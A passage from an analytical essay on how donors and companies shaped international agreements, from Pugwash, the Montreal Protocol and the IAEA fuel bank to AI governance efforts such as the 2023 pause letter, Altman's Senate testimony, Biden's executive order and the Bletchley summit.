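Eaton's stake was political. Library and Archives Canada describes him as a strong advocate of friendly relations with the communist world, and he received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. That reputation may have helped bring Soviet scientists to Nova Scotia, but it also gave Western officials reason to be suspicious.

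Eaton and the scientists soon fell out over the purpose of the conferences. He wanted to include people from outside science and make the meetings part of his own wider program. The scientists believed that their authority depended on keeping to subjects connected with their work, and they gradually separated him from the conferences. They also wrote the movement's official history, which describes his role as limited to money and logistics. Later accounts that rely on that history may give him too little credit.

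Histories of Pugwash often credit it with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The best evidence for this is Pugwash's role in the debate over verification. The American and Soviet governments had argued for years about how to tell a secret underground test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could record tremors without a foreign crew. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December.

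This evidence is unusual because it shows a specific mechanism passing from a private meeting into an exchange between leaders. But the two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and did not need the stations. Pugwash's influence on the negotiations is therefore clearer than its influence on their result. The treaty also had other likely causes, including public alarm about radioactive fallout, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and official test-ban talks that had begun in 1958.

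The Caravan goes further, crediting Pugwash with helping to formulate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other arms agreements. The conferences and their longtime organizer, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The citation, reproduced in McMaster University's *Epilogue*, praises their "efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms, which is weak evidence that they caused any particular treaty.

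The case for Eaton himself is weaker still, because it also depends on what would have happened without his money. Russell and Rotblat were determined to hold a conference and might have found another donor, though perhaps not as soon. Eaton paid for private conversations that may have made the test ban, a binding international agreement (step 5), a little easier to reach.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

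DuPont, an American chemical company, had far more at stake than Eaton. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam, solvents and aerosol sprays. It sold $600 million of them a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In the 1970s, scientists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States ended most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978.

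For about a decade, DuPont argued against further regulation of CFCs. In a 1986 statement, the company said that the theory predicted only gradual damage, so there had seemed to be time for more research before regulating. World production of CFCs was not growing at the time, and measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone. DuPont's argument depended on both facts, but production began to rise again in the early 1980s, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole.

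By December 1986, DuPont supported worldwide limits on CFC production, according to *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986). In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, promising alternatives existed, and further regulation in the United States looked likely. A purely American rule would have restrained DuPont but not its foreign competitors, while a treaty would restrain them all and create a market for new chemicals that few companies could make.

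Some people involved at the time gave a similar explanation. *Du Pont*, a hostile report by the environmental group Greenpeace, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme. Tolba said the industry had supported the treaty because it phased out chemicals that patents no longer protected and gave companies a chance to sell more profitable ones. The report also quotes the director of DuPont's CFC business, who saw "a tremendous market potential" in replacing the products that regulators were about to restrict. Greenpeace had reason to choose damaging quotations, but both fit the economic argument well.

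DuPont did not have a finished substitute in 1986, but it had a good chance of developing one, and a legal limit on CFCs would make the research worth paying for. In 1988 it still expected safety tests on its leading candidate for refrigeration to take at least five years. It had also recently abandoned a promising replacement for an electronics solvent after the chemical proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

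The treaty's trade rules protected that investment. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later to restrict imports of some products containing them. A country that refused to join would lose customers, and a manufacturer could not easily escape the limits by moving there.

DuPont should not get credit for how strict the treaty was. In early March 1988, about six months after governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC use in half, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still saying that the science did not show a need for "dramatic" cuts in emissions. Three weeks later the company reversed itself and promised to stop making the most damaging CFCs, although it gave no timetable. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that Heckert attributed the change to new findings by a scientific panel that NASA had assembled. His explanation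 is plausible because the reversal came so soon after the panel's findings, and the company's commercial interests had hardly changed in three weeks.

The Montreal Protocol is a step 5 result, and DuPont's 1988 promise was a voluntary commitment, or step 3. DuPont probably made the treaty easier to reach by dropping its opposition and telling governments, in effect, that industry could manage without CFCs. But regulators and scientists had given the company much of its reason for changing position.

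### Warren Buffett and the nuclear fuel bank

Countries with nuclear power plants need enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction than natural uranium does. The machines that enrich it slightly for a reactor can also enrich it further for a bomb. A government that fears losing its foreign supply of fuel can therefore justify building equipment that it could later use for weapons. An international reserve of fuel would remove that justification.

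The idea was well known before Buffett, the American investor who led Berkshire Hathaway, became involved. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published a plan in The Economist that gave a large role to shared fuel facilities. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, then approached Buffett on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonproliferation group that Buffett advised. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, Nunn wanted to create a reserve large enough to refuel a typical large reactor three times, at an estimated cost of $150 million.

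In September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million of Buffett's money, on the condition that governments contribute another $100 million and the agency approve the bank. The United States gave $50 million, the European Union $32 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million. According to NTI, a contribution from Kuwait completed the required $100 million in 2009. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010.

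Finding a home for the fuel took longer. Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of natural uranium, offered a site at a metallurgical plant in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, and signed an agreement with the agency in 2015. Buffett sent a message to the ceremony. He was a patient investor, he told the officials, "but also tell them that I am 84 years old!" (NTI published the text.)

The first fuel arrived on October 17, 2019, according to Dalton (2019), in *LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational*. The French company Orano supplied the 32 cylinders, which traveled by truck, ship and train through Russia. The IAEA's acting head said the agency had never taken on a project of such legal, operational and logistical complexity, according to Kazinform's *IAEA LEU Bank Becomes Operational with Delivery of Low Enriched Uranium*. A second shipment that December,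 thirteen years after the offer, completed the planned stock.

Buffett had no obvious commercial reason to give the money. His case has the clearest evidence of influence of the four, because he publicly set specific terms, governments then met them, and the agency built the fuel bank he had offered to help fund. Some of those governments might have paid for a fuel bank anyway, since officials had discussed the idea for years, but his offer gave them a price, a partner and a reason to commit their own money.

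The agreement with Kazakhstan is legally binding, so the fuel bank formally reaches step 5. It is a very modest example, because the agreement binds only one country and an international agency, and governments can use the bank without giving up enrichment. BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* reported Nunn's argument that the bank takes away a pretext for building enrichment plants. A government that wants the option of a bomb can still find another pretext. The evidence that Buffett helped create the bank is much stronger than the evidence that the bank has kept any country from enriching uranium.

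### What the Baruch Plan lacked

The later agreements required much less than Baruch's plan, under which countries would have handed an entire technology to an international authority. Baruch had even hoped to negotiate the elimination of all weapons, until the secretary of state told him to keep to atomic energy. The 1963 treaty prohibited some nuclear tests but did not restrict the weapons themselves, the Montreal Protocol at first covered a short list of chemicals, and the fuel bank needed money and a warehouse.

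The compliance checks in his plan were, if anything, too intrusive for the Soviet Union to accept, because foreign officials would have worked inside Soviet mines and plants. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. Checking was less intrusive in the successful cases. Countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far outside the country that set it off. A limited number of companies made CFCs, so governments could track production and trade. The IAEA owns the fuel in its bank and can count the cylinders.

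Baruch also had a willing and very powerful state sponsor in the United States, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which did not want to join. The fuel bank could go ahead once a few governments had paid for it and Kazakhstan had agreed to host it. The Montreal Protocol needed many more countries, and its trade rules gave reluctant ones a reason to take part. Supporters of the Baruch Plan had no comparable way to pressure Stalin.

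Finally, those who give something up under an agreement need money or another benefit in return. Buffett and the donor governments provided cash, while chemical companies could expect to earn money from substitutes for CFCs. In 1990 governments also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch. The Baruch Plan offered access to peaceful atomic energy, but the Soviet Union expected to develop that itself, and the plan offered no substitute for a bomb.

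These conditions are a rough guide at best, since they come from a handful of cases and from looking back at what worked. They may also mostly describe easy problems. If Baruch had asked for something as small as a fuel bank, he might have succeeded, but the arms race would have continued.

Proposals for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA face additional difficulties. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most AI development, that the technology has spread much more widely than atomic technology had in the 1940s, and that outsiders can more easily detect nuclear tests and control nuclear supplies. A hotline or a shared safety test would still be a narrow request like Buffett's, while a slowdown agreed between the United States and China would be closer to what Baruch wanted.

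## The first calls on AI, 2015 to 2022

The first wealthy people to worry about advanced AI mostly paid for research, and for several years they asked governments for very little. Around 2010, the idea that machines might become more intelligent than people and escape human control interested only a small circle of researchers and writers. Many of them had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most of the early money came from three technology entrepreneurs: Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz.

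### The early donors

The first was Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. By 2011 he was talking to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He was a major donor to MIRI, and in 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with nearly $200,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* He also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, in 2014.

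The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications on behalf of donors, started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants that year, up from the $22 million he reported for 2021. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main round for 2026, which Moskovitz also supports. Recipients range from METR, which tests frontier models, to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to their development.

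Tallinn also had money in AI companies. He had invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and served as a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a British AI company in which his investment firm held almost 9 percent of the shares. In 2021 he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz, also a donor, took part.

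Musk brought the subject far more publicity. In January 2015, after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, he promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was following the experts: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) announced the donation.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 projects shared about $7 million, according to Fortune (2015). Most of the money went to technical work, such as ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behavior. Some paid for policy research. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million for a research center run by Oxford and Cambridge.

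Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's program because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) shows how small the field was. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round of applications, eleven years before he addressed the Security Council. Open Philanthropy, then one of the main funders of AI safety, also worried that work on AI risk might lead to "counterproductive regulation," although on balance it expected the grant to make that less likely.

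Two years later, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory building advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance (Open Philanthropy 2017). The same year, it recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million, for MIRI, which studied the dangers of advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how the laboratory was run, but it also helped a future frontier company grow.

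Open Philanthropy's largest early investment in policy was a $55 million grant in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center hired dozens of analysts, and its first director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff in 2021. Some of the center's early reports recommended tighter export controls on the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. Moskovitz's money gave Washington expertise on AI that officials could use to compete with China as well as to cooperate with it.

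### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, FLI brought researchers and business leaders to the Asilomar conference center in California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI. Musk signed them, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who led an AI research group at Google. The principles have more than 5,700 signatories, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk.

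The fifth principle, on "race avoidance," was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." In another principle, the signers opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. They did not define corner-cutting or appoint anyone to look for it, and they gave governments no part in preventing a race between companies. In 2026 Amodei asked for government help with much the same problem.

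Some of the signers were already rivals. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control AI. He and Hassabis may have signed sincerely, but neither had promised to slow down unilaterally.

In 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the principles by name, which leaves little doubt about their influence. The resolution created no legal duties, and it was a minor step 3 result on the five-step scale.

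### The founders' letter of 2017

Later in 2017, company founders made a more specific appeal to governments that were about to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The discussions fell under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, was a key organizer of the letter and released it at an AI conference in Melbourne that August. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed it. The letter's web page gives a total of 110 signatures, and Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, counts nearly 100 companies.

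In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders urged governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid the weapons' destabilizing effects, and they offered their engineers' technical advice. They did not ask for a ban in the letter, though news outlets often describe it as a call for one. The demand for a ban was in the press release, as Fortune (2017) noted at the time. The softer text probably attracted more signatures, and it left governments free to agree with the founders while refusing a ban.

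Musk and Hassabis were the best-known signers. Most of the others ran smaller robotics and software companies, including two in Russia and two in China, and no large arms manufacturer signed. Most signers therefore gave up little, because they were asking governments to restrict a product they did not sell. Some had a mild commercial interest in the restriction. Yoshua Bengio, who had founded an AI company in Montreal, said that autonomous weapons would hurt the development of AI's good applications and also offended his sense of ethics.

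Walsh said that an earlier letter, which thousands of researchers had signed in 2015, helped push autonomous weapons up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. That is possible, but governments had already agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons, and their experts first met in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the time the founders wrote their letter in 2017, 123 countries had agreed to set up a formal expert group. They had done so in December 2016, when 19 of them already wanted a ban. The group's first meeting was due to start on August 21, 2017, the day after FLI published the founders' letter, but the UN had already canceled it because a few countries had not paid their dues, and had rescheduled it for November.

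### The talks in Geneva

The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A new rule requires several such decisions. The members first give the expert group a mandate, then the experts agree on a report, and then the members decide whether to open negotiations. The negotiated text also needs consensus.

At the end of 2021 the process stalled at the third of these stages. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move toward binding rules. The members later gave the experts a new mandate, running to 2026, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. This let the experts discuss what the rules might contain while their governments still disagreed about whether the rules would be binding.

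Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By August 2026, more than 70 countries were ready. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's members among them, just over half of the total. The experts' chairman told a United Nations meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

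The members met again in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. A group of 50 countries, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the American government largely preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarized these positions from a report in The Guardian.

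*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, but his account is detailed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by the last night its supporters were giving up one word after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. "Protocol" became "instrument." At about two in the morning, a draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

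The countries finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

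Nine years after the founders' letter, the talks had gone beyond putting the issue on an official agenda but had not produced a declaration of shared rules. The letter brought attention to a process already under way, and nothing suggests that it changed the position of any government that opposed binding rules. American and Russian founders signed it, but their governments went on to lead the opposition to such rules. As with the Baruch Plan, the countries with the most to give up would have received little in return.

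Supporters could avoid needing Russian or American consent by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997. But Russia, the United States and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

### The OECD principles

Governments agreed much faster on AI principles that were not legally binding. In May 2019 the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, adopted AI principles together with six other countries. The principles call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights, and is transparent, safe and accountable, and they recommend that governments cooperate across borders. A month later G20 leaders, including those of the United States, China and Russia,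 welcomed a version drawn from the OECD's text.

All three of those governments could accept the text because it required so little of them. It sets no limits on weapons or the speed of AI development, and it includes no inspections or penalties. It is a step 3 result, like the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in 2026, though far more governments supported it.

Businesses took part mainly as advisers. The OECD asked more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and other groups to prepare its AI principles, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Companies also advise the OECD through a permanent official body, Business at OECD. Tallinn similarly advised the European Commission as a member of its expert group on AI, which published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019.

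The companies do not seem to have started the process. Japan proposed common principles for AI development to the other G7 governments in April 2016, nine months before the Asilomar meeting. The OECD text and the Asilomar principles share themes such as safety and transparency, but dozens of other ethics codes from those years have them too, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. Companies had a better chance to affect the wording, in meetings that few outsiders followed, much as Culpepper found with takeover rules. It is hard to tell which phrases the business members got into the text.

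The OECD's text was voluntary, but the European Union based the legal definition of an AI system in its 2024 AI Act closely on the OECD's definition, which governments had revised in 2023. That definition helps determine which products the law covers.

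## The letters, hearings and summits of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months executives were asking governments for far more than company founders had asked of the UN in 2017. They proposed licenses for powerful models and an international inspection agency, and some wanted a pause in development. Over the next two years, governments held summits and collected pledges from companies, and the United States issued an executive order. But millions of people had seen what the technology could do by then through ChatGPT, so officials might have acted even if executives hadn't appealed to them.

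### Three calls in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, released eight days earlier. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, oversight of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. Products already on the market could stay there, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

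Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became news on March 29. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. Most of the prominent signatories were academics, but the businesspeople included Musk, Tallinn, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp, and the chief executives of Getty Images and Stability AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

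Some of the signers stood to gain from a pause. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and become a critic of the company. About two weeks before the letter's date, he registered a new AI company in Nevada, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Stability AI was best known for an image generator and had no language model near the limit. Getty, a photo agency, was suing Stability AI for copying its pictures. Wozniak had no obvious stake in a pause.

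Kahn noted that the signers did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, called the idea terrible. He argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain, because it exaggerated what their products could do. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the debate but did not offer to pause.

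No laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, so a short pause might have changed little for the company. The letter mostly got press attention, step 1 on the five-step scale, but it also reached some legislators. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded publicly. They rejected the letter's more alarmist claims, shared some of its concerns and asked for a global summit on AI.

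Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a different proposal on May 22 in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might, within ten years, surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced projects. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make those parts compulsory.

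The founders also suggested that developers might agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress, which is close to what Amodei called pacing in 2026. They opposed stopping altogether, partly because enforcing a halt would take something like a global surveillance regime. But an agency able to find every project above the threshold would need a good deal of surveillance too. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would be enough. They did not explain why rival states would admit the inspectors, and Baruch's plan had failed over the same problem.

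The agency would not have covered anything OpenAI was selling. The founders wrote that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that models below a high threshold should not face licenses or audits. Both people who sincerely feared only future systems and a company protecting its current products would draw the line there. Three weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favor an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He appointed an advisory body that October, but in 2024 it stopped short of recommending such an agency, so the idea got no further than step 2, a place on an official agenda.

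On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the third call, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, a US congressman and several Chinese academics. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers.

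The center wanted to make it easier for people to voice such fears and see how many others shared them. The sentence proposed no particular remedy, so the heads of the three leading laboratories could sign it without having to slow down or accept inspections, which is probably why they endorsed it and not the pause letter. Still, executives rarely say publicly that their industry's product might kill everyone, and the sentence was short enough for politicians to repeat.

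### Altman's testimony and the closed forums

By then Altman had taken his case to Congress. On May 15 he reportedly spoke for two hours at a private dinner with about 60 lawmakers, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. The next day he testified before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had founded AI companies.

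Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping, and audits by independent experts. He said the easiest way to decide which models needed a license would be to measure the computing power used to build them, but he preferred to go by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

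Montgomery disagreed about the agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely mainly on existing regulators. Marcus favored a safety review before widespread release, like the one for new drugs. All three witnesses had asked for regulation, but their plans were incompatible.

Altman was more tentative about international cooperation than he would be in OpenAI's proposal six days later. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised the problem of China, Altman said a world organization might not be necessary, as long as some set of controls had a global effect.

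In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a series of nine private "AI Insight Forums." The 22 guests at the first one included Altman, Musk, Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. CDIA's *Topics and Issues* also lists Jack Clark of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face as guests. More than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions, and the session was closed to the press. About 60 percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent."

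Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, he recounted in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The question was broad enough for everyone to agree, but the guests differed on particular measures. Fortune (2023) reported that IBM's chief executive opposed the licenses that other companies favored, and that Musk said afterward that he thought a new agency was likely.

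Later forums had a wider range of guests, including union leaders and civil rights groups. At the eighth, on December 6, Schumer asked 17 participants to estimate the probability that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. But executives at AI companies had signed the extinction statement, so a financial interest did not always lead people to deny the danger.

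Judging by the list of topics in Fortune (2023), none of the nine sessions was mainly about international cooperation. At the session on national security, Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in his opening remarks, and most of the industry guests asked for more government spending on AI.

The forums had a traceable influence on one official document. After the first session, Schumer said a participant had called for $32 billion for AI innovation. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a policy plan that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. They took the figure from a federal commission that had been chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who attended the first and last forums. Funding was the clearest request to carry over from the hearing and the forums. The senators left most of the regulatory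 questions to committees, and Congress did not create the agency Altman had proposed, so the hearing and the forums count as step 2 results.

### The White House commitments and the executive order

The Biden administration moved faster. On May 4, 2023, Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella met Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials at the White House, and Biden dropped in. Officials told the executives to return in a month with ideas for rules. The office of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led AI policy, then worked with the companies to list what they might accept, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*.

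Seven companies announced the resulting commitments in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to let outsiders help test their models before release, to share information about risks and to develop ways of labeling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. This was a step 3 result, and the companies certainly influenced it, because they helped draft the commitments. For the same reason, the commitments probably required little that the companies were unwilling to do.

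Biden's executive order of October 30 went further, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. A lower threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological data. Operators of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations.

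Because these duties were legally binding, the order was a step 4 result, at least until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It was a modest result, since a company had to report a dangerous test result but could still release the model. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of the main threshold, so the rule at first applied to no model known to the public. Three months after the order was issued, the White House AI Council met to hear what federal agencies had completed, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

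The order's threshold resembles the one Altman had told the Senate would be easiest to apply. This is weak evidence that he influenced it, because researchers were already discussing using computing power to decide which models to regulate, and the order left out the licensing requirement he had asked for.

### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

White House officials mostly credited ChatGPT with prompting their work on AI. In early April 2023, aides showed Biden the chatbot turning a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song, according to Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. Senior officials had already made AI a priority by then, and that spring they began meeting about it two or three times a week. A member of the government's AI advisory committee spoke of a "wake-up call." A Ben's Bites profile of Arati Prabhakar, the science adviser who brought the laptop for Biden's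 demonstration, traces the whole effort to ChatGPT's effect on the public.

Reed said Biden was alarmed by what he had seen firsthand, including fake images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given him more to worry about (Fortune, 2023). Reed himself was more concerned about cloned voices and fraud than about extinction. He had sharpened these concerns in a meeting with the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group he had helped set up.

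The dates support these accounts. The White House had begun its work before OpenAI proposed its agency and the extinction statement appeared, so neither call can have started the process. The pause letter came earlier, but Reed and Prabhakar do not seem to have cited it as a reason for acting. At Altman's hearing, Senator Josh Hawley gave a similar explanation for Congress's interest, saying that a year earlier the technology "had not burst into public consciousness."

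However, officials' accounts are biased too. Reed had spent years criticizing Silicon Valley and had little reason to credit its executives for his policy. Popularity alone also does not usually lead to regulation. Social media had billions of users for a decade while Congress passed almost no rules for it. Senators and White House aides said they wanted to avoid repeating that failure.

This time the industry was not united in opposition. Executives had "practically begged for regulation," according to *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023). Their requests made it politically safer to act, and their meetings with officials affected the content of the commitments. Some federal action was likely after ChatGPT anyway, but without the companies' cooperation it would probably have come more slowly and met lawsuits or heavier lobbying. Separating ChatGPT's influence from Altman's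 is also somewhat artificial, since he ran the company that made it and owed his hearing to its success.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The evidence of influence is stronger in Britain. On May 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street and discussed risks including threats to human existence. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech on October 26, a few days before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and cited its signers as a reason to take the danger seriously, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

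Evidence of influence is rarely clearer than a head of government repeating a call word for word to justify a meeting on the same subject. But Sunak may also have had other motives. He wanted Britain to be a center of the AI industry and to show that it could lead internationally after leaving the European Union. His government had also announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before both the statement and the Downing Street meeting.

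Investors also worked inside that effort. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI startups and in April had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race toward "God-like AI." Matt Clifford, the co-founder of an investment firm, helped organize the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives. Both men were what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, and now that they were officials themselves, they no longer had to wait for officials to notice their proposals.

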